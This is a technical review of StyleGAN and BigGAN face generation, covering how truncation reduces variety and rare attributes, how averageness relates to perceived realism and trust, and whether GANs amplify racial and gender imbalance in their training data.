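In *Feature Proliferation* (2023), Song, Liang and colleagues traced many StyleGAN2 artifacts to features inside the network with values far from their usual mean. Such a feature can come to dominate the later layers. Setting it to zero in an early layer removed the artifact, and inserting it into a good image produced a similar artifact. Truncation brings these features closer to their mean but also changes the other features. In one example, truncating to psi = 0.7 removed a face's eyeglasses, a rare attribute, while shrinking only the extreme features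 removed the artifact and kept the glasses.

Truncation doesn't help every generator. For small pictures, BigGAN's code has 120 numbers, and its length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is nearly always close to 11 during training. A limit of 0.5 cuts the length to about 3, which practically never occurs in training, and some generators then produce oversaturated pictures. Brock and colleagues found that only 16% of their models tolerated truncation, compared with 60% when they added a penalty that encourages the generator to vary smoothly. StyleGAN's version of truncation worked reliably without such a penalty.

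### A model of a rare attribute

A simple model shows how truncation affects attribute shares. Suppose one coordinate u of a face's latent code, measured from the average, follows a standard normal distribution, and the face has some attribute only when u exceeds a threshold t. With t = 1.75, 4% of faces have the attribute.

StyleGAN's rule multiplies u by psi, so a face now has the attribute only if psi · u exceeds t. That requires u to exceed t/psi, and the share becomes

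share = 1 − Φ(t/psi)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. At psi = 0.75, u has to exceed 2.33 instead of 1.75, and at psi = 0.5 it has to exceed 3.5.

| Truncation level (psi) | Attribute with a 4% share | Attribute with a 20% share | Attribute with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.0% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 11% | 50% |
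| 0.5 | 0.02% | 5% | 50% |

Truncation amplifies an existing imbalance, and rarer attributes lose a larger fraction of their share. At psi = 0.75, the 20% attribute keeps about two thirds of its share and the 4% attribute only a quarter. An attribute whose threshold is at zero stays at 50%, because multiplying u by psi never changes its sign. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* that truncation increased racial imbalance in StyleGAN faces.

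BigGAN's rule also amplifies the imbalance, but it can remove an attribute completely. A limit of 2 reduces the 4% attribute to 1.8%, and any limit below 1.75 reduces it to zero. The 50% attribute again stays at 50%.

The faces that keep the attribute also become more alike. StyleGAN's rule shrinks all the other coordinates by the same factor, so at psi = 0.5 the few remaining faces differ half as much along those coordinates. The result looks like intra-mode collapse combined with amplification.

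A group can also be rare because it combines two common features. If two independent attributes each have a 20% share, 4% of faces have both. That share falls to 1.7% at psi = 0.75 and to 0.2% at psi = 0.5, which is still ten times the share that keeps the single 4% attribute. Truncation therefore most reduces the share of faces that differ from the average in one extreme respect.

### What the model leaves out

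Real attributes depend on many coordinates, but the same arithmetic applies if an attribute appears when a weighted sum of those coordinates exceeds a threshold, because a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers is itself normal. Some evidence suggests that StyleGAN's attributes work roughly this way. Karras and colleagues tested how well a flat boundary in the space of codes could separate faces with and without each of 40 attributes. Their score, which would be 1 for perfect separation, was 3.79 for StyleGAN's w and 10.78 for the input codes of a traditional generator. They had discarded the half of the samples that their classifiers were least sure about, so the real boundaries are less clean.

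The codes w also don't follow a normal distribution exactly, because the mapping network distorts it. The prediction for psi = 0.5 depends on how many codes lie beyond 3.5 standard deviations, and a slightly thicker or thinner tail would change it several-fold. The direction of the effect is much more certain than the figure of 0.02%. Attributes such as age have no sharp threshold. A user may also truncate only some of StyleGAN's layers, which would leave attributes controlled by the other layers unaffected.

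Truncation preserves an even split only if the average code lies on the border between the groups. Suppose the coordinate divides faces into three equal groups, such as young, middle-aged and old, and the average code is in the middle one. The middle group then grows from 33% to 43% of samples at psi = 0.75 and to 61% at psi = 0.5. So a balanced training set doesn't guarantee balanced samples, because truncation increases the share of whichever group contains the average face.

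Mokady, Cohen-Or and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Distilled StyleGAN*, used a parrot generator whose average parrot is green, and truncation gave parrots of all colours greenish feathers. The parrots kept more of their variety when the researchers grouped the codes into clusters and moved each code towards the centre of a similar cluster. This approach would preserve a rare kind of face only if that kind had its own cluster. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) also found a problem with truncating towards a single average. Its generator takes requests such as "flower paintings", and truncation gradually removed the requested subject, so the paper uses a separate average for each request.

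### How much quality for how much variety?

Brock and colleagues measured the trade-off in BigGAN by sampling the same kind of model with different limits. These are their results for pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

| Sampling setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 8.7 | 142 |
| Limit that gives the lowest FID | 7.7 | 178 |
| Limit that matches the Inception score of real photographs | 9.3 | 233 |
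| Limit that gives the highest Inception score | 25 | 291 |

A little truncation improved both the FID and the Inception score, presumably because removing bad pictures helped more than losing some variety hurt. Strong truncation worsened the FID, nearly tripling it, while raising the Inception score well above that of real photographs. The Inception score doesn't penalise a lack of variety within a class, so a generator can score higher than real photographs by producing only typical examples.

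Kynkäänniemi and colleagues plotted precision and recall for StyleGAN's faces at different values of psi. At psi = 0, precision was high and recall was zero. Raising psi increased recall and lowered precision. Strongly truncated faces resembled one another in colour, pose and background. Hats and sunglasses became more common with weaker truncation.

Precision can make strong truncation look better than it is, because a single realistic face repeated 50,000 times can still get a perfect score. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with StyleGAN2 and got a similar curve with the 2019 measure. But two other measures, which compare how densely samples and photographs fill the same region, gave a precision of 0 at psi = 0.

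Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared StyleGAN's truncation rule with alternatives, including one that moves only the outlying codes, bringing them to the edge of the region where codes are common. The two rules did about equally well on precision and recall, but the alternative was clearly better on precision and FID, because StyleGAN's rule also shifts codes already inside that region. The alternative could also preserve rare attributes better. In the threshold model, moving every value of u above 2 back to 2 leaves the 4% attribute at 4%, though a limit below 1.75 would still remove it.

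FID generally rises with stronger truncation in StyleGAN. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) reports an FID of about 37 for untruncated StyleGAN2 faces and 81 at psi = 0.5. Both are far above the 4.40 that Karras and colleagues reported for the original StyleGAN, perhaps because the 2023 paper used a smaller sample, so only the difference between 37 and 81 is informative. At psi = 0.7, Song and colleagues measured an FID of 12.56 with StyleGAN2 and 22.45 with StyleGAN3. Their own method, which shrinks only extreme features, scored 11.91 and 14.31.

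People notice the gain in quality, but it is modest. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. Workers picked the untruncated face over one truncated to psi = 0.5 in 58.7% of pairs, and over one truncated to psi = 0.75 in 55.4%, where 50% would mean no difference. When they compared the two truncated settings, they picked the face at 0.75 in only 52.5% of pairs. In the threshold model, going from 0.75 to 0.5 for that small gain in quality cuts the 4% attribute from 1% to 0.02%.

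### Which settings people use

Many users set psi to about 0.7. Karras and colleagues used this value for the sample faces in the StyleGAN paper, but only in the layers up to 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves colours and fine detail unaffected. They calculated the FIDs without truncation, so the scores are for a different distribution from the one that produced the sample faces. Song and colleagues treat 0.7 as the standard setting, and Maluleke and colleagues note that public demonstrations of generators often use truncation.

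Research stimulus sets differ in how much truncation they use. *Capturing variability in children's faces* used 50,000 faces generated at psi = 0.75. Under the threshold model, a group with a 4% share would supply about 2,000 of those faces without truncation but only 490 with it, and only some of those would be children. Hand selection can restore a group's numbers, but the faces to choose from are still closer to the average than they would be at psi = 1. The StyleGAN2 faces in *When fakes feel real* came from untruncated codes.

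*High Fidelity Synthetic Face Generation for Rosacea Skin Condition from Limited Data* (2023) used truncation with psi = 0.7 to generate 300 faces with rosacea, a condition that reddens the skin. It states that a smaller psi increases variety, but a smaller psi reduces it. Most of the samples varied little in either facial features or rosacea. The small training set may be the main cause, but truncation would have reduced variety further.

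### Truncation is not a failure of training

Training uses only untruncated codes, so the ideal result, in which the generator's distribution q equals the data distribution p, applies only at psi = 1. Even an ideal generator would lose rare attributes at psi = 0.7. If a group is missing from truncated samples, the simplest check is to sample the same generator at psi = 1. If the group then appears at the same share as in the training data, training did not drop it.

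*Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) compares truncation to guidance, a setting in diffusion models that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. In its GAN, stronger truncation improved the match between pictures and captions but worsened FID. Sykes and colleagues say that higher guidance in a Stable Diffusion model reduces the variety of images.

Training choices can also trade variety for quality. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues removed a layer that helps StyleGAN's discriminator detect a lack of variety in a batch, and precision rose while recall fell. Weakening the R1 penalty a hundredfold shifted the balance further. They ask whether truncation would be necessary if training could achieve a similar balance. But a user can reverse truncation by changing one number, while variety lost in training is missing from everything the model generates.

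## Are GAN faces more alike than real faces?

A generator that loses variety, in training or through truncation, should make faces that are more alike than those in its training photographs. In several measurements, generated faces were more alike than real ones, though the gap varies between studies and also appears with diffusion models. Some psychologists think this similarity explains why people so often mistake generated faces for photographs, but the evidence for that is weaker.

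### Measuring the shape of a face

Researchers compare face shapes using landmarks, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Procrustes alignment shifts, scales and rotates each face's points until all the faces line up as closely as possible, leaving only differences in shape. The mean of the aligned points is the average face, and a face's averageness is how close it is to that mean.

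The average squared distance between two faces picked at random from a set is twice the faces' average squared distance from the set's mean. Faces that lie closer to their mean are therefore more alike.

In *AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do*, Boudníková and Kleisner (2024) placed 72 landmarks on each of 197 photographs of Czech men and 200 generated male faces. Half of the generated faces were StyleGAN2 samples from the website This Person Does Not Exist. The other half came from DALL·E 2, OpenAI's text-to-image system, which is not a GAN.

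| Set of faces | V |
|---|---|
| Photographs of Czech men | 0.00396 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.00173 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.00143 |
| Both generated sets together | 0.00289 |

By this measure, the StyleGAN2 faces had 44% of the variation of the photographs, so they typically lay about two thirds as far from their mean as the photographs did from theirs. Pooling the two generated sets raises V, which implies that the two sets have different means.

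The generated faces were also more symmetrical. This fits with their being more average, because averaging a nose that leans left with one that leans right gives a straighter nose.

The selection of images probably exaggerated the gap. A panel of six people discarded generated faces whose apparent age or expression fell outside the range of the photographs, but nobody trimmed the photographs in the same way. The photographs of Czech men also did not come from FFHQ, StyleGAN2's training set, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the two sets of photographs. Boudníková and Kleisner argue that Czech men vary less than Europeans in general, and that a broader comparison would have widened the gap.

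Ivory and Nightingale (2026) used a better reference set in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*. They compared 400 photographs from FFHQ with 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Each set had 50 images for each combination of two genders and four perceived races (Black, East Asian, South Asian and White). Software placed 478 landmarks on each face. Ivory and Nightingale computed a mean face from the photographs in each of the eight groups, then measured how far every face, real or generated, lay from its group's mean.

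| Set of faces | Mean distance from the real average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ photographs | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Adobe Firefly | 0.047 | 0.011 |

The StyleGAN2 faces were closer to the real average than the photographs were, by 0.0067 (p < 0.001). This difference is about half a standard deviation, so the two sets overlap heavily. In a random pair of one StyleGAN2 face and one photograph, the StyleGAN2 face would be closer to the average about 64% of the time.

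The method was slightly biased against this result because Ivory and Nightingale included each photograph in the mean they compared it with. This makes photographs look about 2% closer to the mean than new faces of the same kind would. The StyleGAN2 faces were still 13% closer than the photographs. Measured by squared distance, they had at most about 76% of the photographs' variation, a much smaller loss than Boudníková and Kleisner found.

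The Firefly faces were almost as average as the StyleGAN2 faces, and the difference was not statistically significant. A model can therefore produce average faces without adversarial training. Ivory and Nightingale suggest that truncation pushed the GAN faces towards the mean, and point out that diffusion models do not use it. But many diffusion systems use guidance, which also reduces variety. Firefly's training data may matter too, since Adobe trained it on stock and openly licensed pictures, and people in stock photographs may look more conventional than people on Flickr.

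Landmarks don't capture skin, colouring or hair. Dunn, White and colleagues (2026), in *Too good to be true*, instead used neural networks trained to recognise people. Such a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same person get similar lists. The lists for generated faces lay closer to the centre of all the lists than those for real faces. But these networks are trained on photographs, so they may also respond to subtle peculiarities of generated images that are unrelated to the person's features.

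### Face-space

Psychologists often describe faces as points in a space, an idea called face-space that Tim Valentine set out in 1991. Each dimension is a way faces differ, and the average face is at the centre. In the usual account, typical faces cluster near the centre, and people find them familiar but easily confuse them with one another. Distinctive faces lie further out and are easier to remember.

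When faces differ in many ways, few real faces are close to average in all of them, even though the average face is the most likely single point. Suppose each dimension follows a normal distribution, independently of the others. With one dimension, 68% of faces lie within one standard deviation of the average. With eight, only about 0.2% do, because a face has to be close to average on all eight at once, and the typical distance from the average is 2.7 standard deviations. Eight dimensions would give roughly the spread of distances that Ivory and Nightingale measured.

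People may take a very average face for real because its features are all familiar, or they may find it suspicious because real faces have quirks.

### Does averageness make generated faces look real?

The debate began with Nightingale and Farid's (2022) *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*. They matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 real ones and asked 315 people to judge whether each face they saw was real. The participants were right 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 219 people, who learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and received feedback after each answer, were right only 59.0% of the time.

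Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, divided those judgements by perceived race, then repeated the test on the White faces with 124 new participants. These are the percentages of faces that people judged to be human:

| Faces | Generated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| White, original participants | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Non-White, original participants | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| White, new participants | 65.9% | 51.1% |

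People judged the White generated faces to be human more often than photographs of White people, an effect that Miller and colleagues call hyperrealism. They found no such effect for non-White faces. They labelled 1,046 random photographs from FFHQ, the training data, and about 69% showed White people. They argue that a GAN favours the most common patterns in its training data, so its White faces are especially average and therefore look real.

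In one study, 610 people rated 200 White faces on 14 qualities without being told that some were generated. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how much a face would stand out in a crowd, the generated faces averaged 39.9 and the real ones 52.6. The participants also rated the generated faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable.

The White generated faces looked more average. The explanation also requires the non-White faces to look less average, but the experiment can't show this because nobody rated them. Ratings of distinctiveness didn't help predict which faces people judged human once the statistical model included the other 13 ratings. Good proportions were the strongest predictor. Averageness may still matter, because proportions, familiarity and memorability are all related to it, and a model that includes them may leave little for averageness itself to explain.

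Ivory and Nightingale ran a simpler test with their landmark distances. If averageness makes generated faces look real, people should judge more average faces less accurately. They found no significant relationship between averageness and accuracy in any of 24 groups, defined by image source, gender and perceived race.

Their result is less clear-cut than that, because each group contained only 50 faces, too few to detect a weak effect. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, accuracy fell as averageness rose, by a mean of about 3 percentage points per standard deviation. If there were no relationship, all eight slopes would have the same sign only about once in 128 times. So there is probably a weak effect, but it is much too small to explain hyperrealism. The StyleGAN2 faces were half a standard deviation more average than the photographs, which would account for about 1.5 points, whereas Miller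 and colleagues found a gap of 17 points for White faces in the original data.

In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 participants rated 20 Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than 20 photographs of real faces (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale). But Ivory and Nightingale's landmarks, applied to a larger set of Firefly faces, showed the opposite. How average a face looks to people apparently depends on more than the position of its features.

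Averageness is somewhat more strongly linked to trust. Nightingale and Farid's participants rated generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones, a difference of about 0.3 points near the middle of their seven-point scale. Ivory and Nightingale found that trust rose significantly with averageness in five of the eight StyleGAN2 groups. Across all eight, trust rose by an average of about 0.3 points per standard deviation of averageness, so the extra averageness of generated faces might account for roughly half of the difference in trust.

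### People who treat averageness as a warning

Dunn and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and 89 controls with above-average ability. Each person judged 200 White faces, half of them generated. According to Dolan (2026), in *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, the super-recognisers were right 57.3% of the time and the controls 50.7%.

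The super-recognisers were more likely to call a face generated the closer it lay to the centre of the networks' face-space, a measure of how average it was. The controls' judgements showed no such pattern and relied more on apparent age, with older-looking faces tending to be assumed real.

The controls did not judge the most central faces to be human more often, which they should have done if being average made these faces convincing. The super-recognisers' behaviour fits the other prediction, that a face without quirks looks suspicious. However, their advantage was small, and the result does not show how much of it came from noticing a lack of quirks.

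Super-recognisers were also better at spotting StyleGAN3 faces. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), they spotted 41% of the generated faces, while two control groups spotted 30% and 31%. All three groups spotted fewer than half, so people again tended to take generated faces for real. A short lesson on rendering flaws helped super-recognisers and controls by about the same amount, which suggests that the super-recognisers' original advantage did not come from noticing flaws.

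People may be able to learn to use averageness to spot generated faces. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to look for faces that were unusually symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive, and unusually low in expressiveness, distinctiveness and memorability. The training almost doubled their accuracy. The differences are evidently visible, but untrained viewers ignore or misread them.

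### Are generated faces harder to remember?

Face-space theory predicts that average faces are harder to remember because they are easy to confuse. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, seem to have found the reverse. Their 54 participants rated the attractiveness of 32 faces, half of them generated, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces and tried to pick the one they had seen before, and were right for 72.9% of the generated faces and 66.6% of the real ones.

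The overall advantage for generated faces came entirely from pairs that mixed a generated face with a real one. In those pairs, participants were right 79.8% of the time when they had studied the generated face, but only 58.2% when they had studied the real one. They seem to have favoured the generated face whether or not they had seen it. When both faces were generated, accuracy was 65.5%, against 74.8% when both were real.

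A simple model reproduces this pattern. In this model, each face's familiarity varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, and people pick the more familiar of the two faces. Studying a face adds 0.95 to its familiarity if it is real and 0.56 if it is generated. Generated faces also start out 0.63 more familiar than real ones.

| Face studied earlier | New face | Observed accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
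| Generated | Generated | 65.5% | 65% |
| Real | Real | 74.8% | 75% |
| Generated | Real | 79.8% | 80% |
| Real | Generated | 58.2% | 59% |

The model uses three adjustable parameters to fit four results, so the close fit is only mild support for it. But it agrees with Miller and colleagues' ratings, in which generated faces seemed more familiar and less memorable. On this reading, the experiment supports the face-space prediction, because people learned less about each generated face and an initial sense of familiarity hid the difference.

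The experiment is limited evidence about GANs because the faces came from Generated Photos, a commercial service, and Sulimani and colleagues do not name the type of model behind it. They also used the same pictures for study and test, so participants could have remembered the pictures instead of the faces.

### Truncation, screening and matching

None of these experiments used a random sample of what a generator produces.

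| Study | Generated faces | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Boudníková and Kleisner | 100 StyleGAN2, 100 DALL·E 2 | European men with neutral expressions, within the photographs' range of apparent age |
| Nightingale and Farid | 400 StyleGAN2 | Equal numbers by gender and perceived race, without obvious flaws |
| Dunn and colleagues | 100 StyleGAN2 | White, without obvious flaws |
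| Gray and colleagues | 80 StyleGAN3 | 60 White and 20 non-White, one person per picture, no hats or glasses |
| Sulimani and colleagues | 32 from Generated Photos | White, each made to resemble a particular real face |

Miller and colleagues took their GAN faces from Nightingale and Farid's set, as did Ivory and Nightingale, so any peculiarity of those 400 faces would affect both studies' results.

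Truncation could account for the whole gap in shape. If, as a rough approximation, a face's distance from the average shrinks in proportion to psi, the truncation level, a generator that had learned FFHQ perfectly would produce Ivory and Nightingale's 13% reduction at a psi of 0.87. It would produce the reduction of about a third in Boudníková and Kleisner's study at 0.66, close to the common setting of 0.7. Neither paper gives the truncation level of its faces, and neither do Miller and colleagues, Gray and colleagues or Sulimani and colleagues. The approximation is also crude for Ivory and Nightingale's data, because truncation pulls every face towards one average, while they measured distances from eight group averages.

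StyleGAN tends to draw unusual faces badly, so discarding flawed images also removes many unusual faces and leaves a set closer to the average. If the screeners had rejected exactly the 30% of faces furthest from the average, the mean distance of the rest would have fallen by half a standard deviation, which is the entire gap that Ivory and Nightingale measured. Real screening would not follow distance so closely, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

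Nightingale and Farid chose real faces to resemble the generated ones in age, race, gender and general appearance, which probably made the photographs less varied than FFHQ as a whole. A random sample of FFHQ photographs might have shown a wider gap in variety between real and generated faces.

Balancing by perceived race also hides any amplification of racial imbalance, since researchers can keep sampling until they have enough faces from a scarce group. These studies can show that generated faces are more alike within a group, but not whether the generator produces each group in the right proportion.

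To isolate the effect of training, a researcher could generate faces at psi = 1, keep all of them, and compare them with randomly chosen FFHQ photographs using the same landmarks. Any remaining gap could then come from blending of neighbouring features, or intra-mode collapse, but not from truncation or screening.

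## Does a GAN exaggerate the imbalance in its training data?

Two studies compared the mix of faces in the training photographs with the mix in random samples of GAN output, and they disagreed. Jain and colleagues found that GANs produced a smaller share of women and a much smaller share of non-white faces than the training data contained. Maluleke and colleagues found that the racial mix of the generated faces was almost the same as in the training data. Experiments on face perception usually can't settle the question because they balance their stimuli by group.

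### Engineering professors

Jain and colleagues collected 17,245 headshots from the online faculty directories of 47 US engineering schools and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. Most showed white men. They trained DCGAN and Progressive GAN three times each, for 50 passes through the photographs. Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features and whether its skin colour was white, and the majority's answer became the label. In a second test, a commercial gender classifier from Microsoft labelled 5,000 training photographs and 5,000 images from each GAN. This test also included AdaGAN, which was designed to reduce mode collapse.

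| Attribute | Labelled by | Training photographs | DCGAN | Progressive GAN | AdaGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly feminine features | Workers | 20% | 6.67% | not significantly lower | not tested |
| Non-white skin | Workers | 24% | 1.33% | 11.33% | not tested |
| Female | Classifier | 16.5% | 11.8% | 14.8% | 3.9% |

Jain and colleagues based their figures on few images. *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias*, Jain's 2020 master's thesis, reports that the DCGAN samples were 50 training photographs and 50 images from each of three trained generators. The 24% non-white share in the training sample is therefore 12 photographs, and the true share in the full training set could be from about 14% to 37%. DCGAN's 1.33% is 2 images out of 150, which is far too few to be explained by chance. The evidence against Progressive GAN is weaker. If its 11.33% is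 17 images out of 150, the test that Jain and colleagues used gives a p-value of about 0.014, but they report 0.001.

The drop in the share of women was smaller when measured with the classifier, which labelled many more images. In the thesis, a repeat with 1,000 images from each of five DCGAN runs gave 11.4%, close to the 11.8% in the table. AdaGAN's very low figure is hard to interpret because the classifier could not label 11.8% of the generated images, compared with 3.1% of the photographs.

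Blurred images may explain part of the gap between the workers' labels and the classifier's. For every DCGAN image, at least three workers saw masculine features and at least seven saw white skin. Jain considers whether the generator draws minority faces less convincingly or people tend to call an unclear face male and white. He leans towards the first explanation because workers rarely chose "neither" or "can't tell". But people who default to male and white would rarely choose those answers either, so some of the measured loss could come from the labelling.

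Another experiment in the thesis avoids ambiguous faces by using computer-drawn scenes. Each scene contained two objects, each with one of three shapes and one of three colours, giving 81 combinations. Jain trained DCGAN three times on an even mix and three times on a mix in which some combinations were almost nine times as common as others, then sorted 1,000 samples from each run by hand. With the even mix, the generator produced some combinations more often than others, but most shortfalls were slight. With the uneven mix, several rare combinations became rarer still. In one run 45 combinations never appeared, whereas a generator that matched the training mix would miss about 20 at most in 1,000 samples. This is good evidence that DCGAN can amplify an imbalance.

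Jain suggests that a discriminator trained on few minority examples is worse at spotting fake minority images, so it scores them too high. The usual generator loss, −log D(G(z)), gives weak gradients for images that already score well, so minority images would improve slowly. That could explain why generated minority faces are poor in quality, but not why they are rare, because training pushes the generator toward images that score high.

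### What FFHQ contains

Most later audits use StyleGAN models trained on FFHQ. Workers labelled 1,000 FFHQ photographs for Maluleke and colleagues and judged 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. The white share matches Miller and colleagues' count.

For gender and age, Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, used a public set of labels for the whole dataset. These classify 55.3% of the faces as female and give the following ages:

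| Perceived age | Share of FFHQ |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 14.5% |
| 11–20 | 11% |
| 21–30 | 29% |
| 31–40 | 22.2% |
| 41–50 | 12.6% |
| 51–60 | 7.2% |
| Over 60 | 3.4% |

Leyva, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias Effects on Face Image Synthesis*, labelled all 70,000 photographs themselves and found mainly women aged 16 to 40. They warn that race is hard to judge from a picture, especially for people they would class as Latin, African or Middle Eastern. The measured shares of small groups therefore depend partly on who does the labelling.

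### A controlled test with StyleGAN2-ADA

Maluleke and colleagues controlled the imbalance by drawing three sets of 12,000 images from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 public photographs labelled for perceived race, gender and age. The sets were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with white faces making up the rest. The researchers trained a StyleGAN2-ADA generator on each set at 128 × 128 pixels. Three workers labelled each of 1,000 generated images per model, and the researchers discarded answers from workers who failed hidden test questions. They did the same for a generator trained on FFHQ. They did not use truncation for any of the generated images.

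The shares below count only the faces that workers labelled Black or white.

| Training set | Black share in training data | Black share in samples (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 20% Black | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace, 50% Black | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace, 80% Black | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

Every training share lies inside the interval for the generated samples. In both uneven FairFace sets, the minority's share was slightly higher in the samples than in training. Pooling those two results gives a minority share of 21.2%, plus or minus 2.2 points, so the minority's share is unlikely to have fallen by much more than one point.

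The count leaves out about 18% of the 3,000 FairFace-style images because workers judged the faces neither Black nor white, and another 15% because they could not determine a race, although the generators had trained only on faces labelled Black or white. Labelling accounts for some of this, since the workers' answers matched FairFace's own labels for only 76% of real photographs. The undetermined faces were mostly in bad images. Workers could not determine a race for 41% of the lowest-quality quarter, compared with 3% of the highest. If a generator produced worse images of one group, more of that group would drop out of the count. But the remaining shares matched the training data in all three sets, which would be unlikely if the exclusions were hiding a large loss.

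The FFHQ result is weaker because the group is small. The training photographs and the generated images were each sampled 1,000 at a time, which gives a 4% share a margin of error of about 1.2 points. A comparison of this size would probably detect a fall from 4% to 2% but would usually miss a fall to 3%. Detecting the smaller fall four times out of five would take about 5,300 images in each sample.

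Truncation had a much larger effect than training. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to 0%. The threshold model described earlier predicts 0.02%, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. Maluleke and colleagues then generated 10,000 images at each of 11 truncation levels and labelled them with a classifier that was 84% accurate. When the generator had been trained mostly on Black faces, truncation raised their share, so it favoured whichever group was the majority in the training data.

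### Quality by group

A generator could preserve a group's share of the faces and still produce poor images of that group. The three FairFace generators had nearly identical FID scores of 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68. Maluleke and colleagues also asked workers to compare pairs of faces, as in their truncation test. Faces from the generator trained on 80% white faces won 53.9% of comparisons against faces from the one trained on 80% Black faces, a small but statistically clear advantage.

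They then ranked 3,000 generated faces using 54,000 such comparisons. The best faces of each group came mostly from the generator trained on the most faces of that group. After adjusting for how many white faces each generator should make, the generator trained on 80% white faces produced 42% of the top 50 white faces, and the one trained on 20% produced 22%. For Black faces, the corresponding figures were 45% and 17%. Among the top 500 faces of each group, the three generators contributed almost equally. Being in the minority therefore seems to have reduced the number of highly convincing images of a group, with little effect on the rest.

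Workers also preferred white faces overall. These made up 48% of the top quarter of the ranking and 15% of the bottom quarter. But workers also preferred the white face in 55.2% of 1,700 pairs of real photographs, so some of the gap must come from the photographs or the workers. Because the study didn't record who the workers were, it is unknown whether they favoured faces of their own race.

### Why the two studies disagree

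The minority made up roughly a fifth of the training data in both studies, so its size can't explain the disagreement. The studies differ in most other features of their design.

| | Jain and colleagues | Maluleke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generators | DCGAN, Progressive GAN, AdaGAN | StyleGAN2-ADA |
| Training photographs | 17,245 | 12,000 per FairFace set |
| Resolution | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
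| Photographs shown during training | about 0.9 million | 25 million |
| Generated images labelled by workers | 150 per model | 1,000 per model |

The choice of generator matters. On the same headshots, Progressive GAN kept far more non-white faces than DCGAN and, according to the classifier's labels, more women. StyleGAN2-ADA, a later design, uses the R1 penalty and augmentation, which both reduce the training failures described earlier. It also trained on about 29 times as many images, counting repeats. Since the generator and the length of training changed together, the two studies can't show how much each contributed.

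Perera and Patel tested the effect of dataset size by training StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 faces. With only 300 or 700 images, the samples leaned towards men when the photographs came from FFHQ and towards women when they came from FairFace. The gender mix stayed close to even with more than 1,000 images, and the racial mix did so at every size. A GAN trained on too little data can therefore skew the gender mix, but these results can't show that it amplifies an existing imbalance, because neither gender was a minority in the training set.

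Age was an exception. The training images were split equally among seven age groups, yet the GANs consistently made too few faces aged 11 to 20 or over 60. Errors by the age classifier may partly explain this. Perera and Patel trained it on FFHQ, where only 3.4% of faces are over 60, and tested it on 300 images, which would include about ten such faces. Its overall accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognises faces over 60.

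Labelling could also explain some of the disagreement, since default guesses of "male" and "white" would have had more effect on blurred 64 × 64 images than on sharper ones. But it could hardly explain the results for computer-drawn scenes, where DCGAN also lost rare combinations. The evidence suggests that DCGAN amplifies imbalances and that a well-trained StyleGAN2-ADA roughly preserves the racial mix when the minority is about a fifth of the data. It is unclear whether StyleGAN2-ADA also preserves much smaller groups.

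### Audits with no training baseline

Many audits measure only the generated faces, so they can show that the output is skewed but not whether the generator made the skew worse. *On Biased Behavior of GANs for Face Verification* (Kotti, Vatsa and Singh, 2022) used a classifier to label StyleGAN2-ADA faces and found them mostly white and most often aged 20 to 29. The training set, FFHQ, is also mostly white, and its largest age group is people in their twenties, so a generator that reproduced those proportions would give the same result.

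Kotti and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of a face-verification system, which decides whether two pictures show the same person. One copy learned from about 10,000 faces generated by DiscoFaceGAN, a different GAN, and the other from real laboratory photographs. The researchers measured how often each copy accepted a true match for Asian, Black, Indian and white people. At the strictest setting, the standard deviation of these rates across the groups was 8.8 percentage points after training on generated faces and 7.0 after training on photographs. At two looser settings, it was smaller with generated faces. The results therefore give only mixed support to their conclusion that generated faces increase racial bias.

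Leyva and colleagues report that a StyleGAN trained on all of FFHQ rarely generated African or Asian men. They note that both groups have far fewer training photographs than white men, but they don't report what share of the generated faces each group made up, so the shortage could reflect the data. When they trained a separate generator for each group, more photographs generally gave better images, but the number needed varied by group. The generator for white women needed nearly 50% more training images than the one for Latin women to reach about the same FID.

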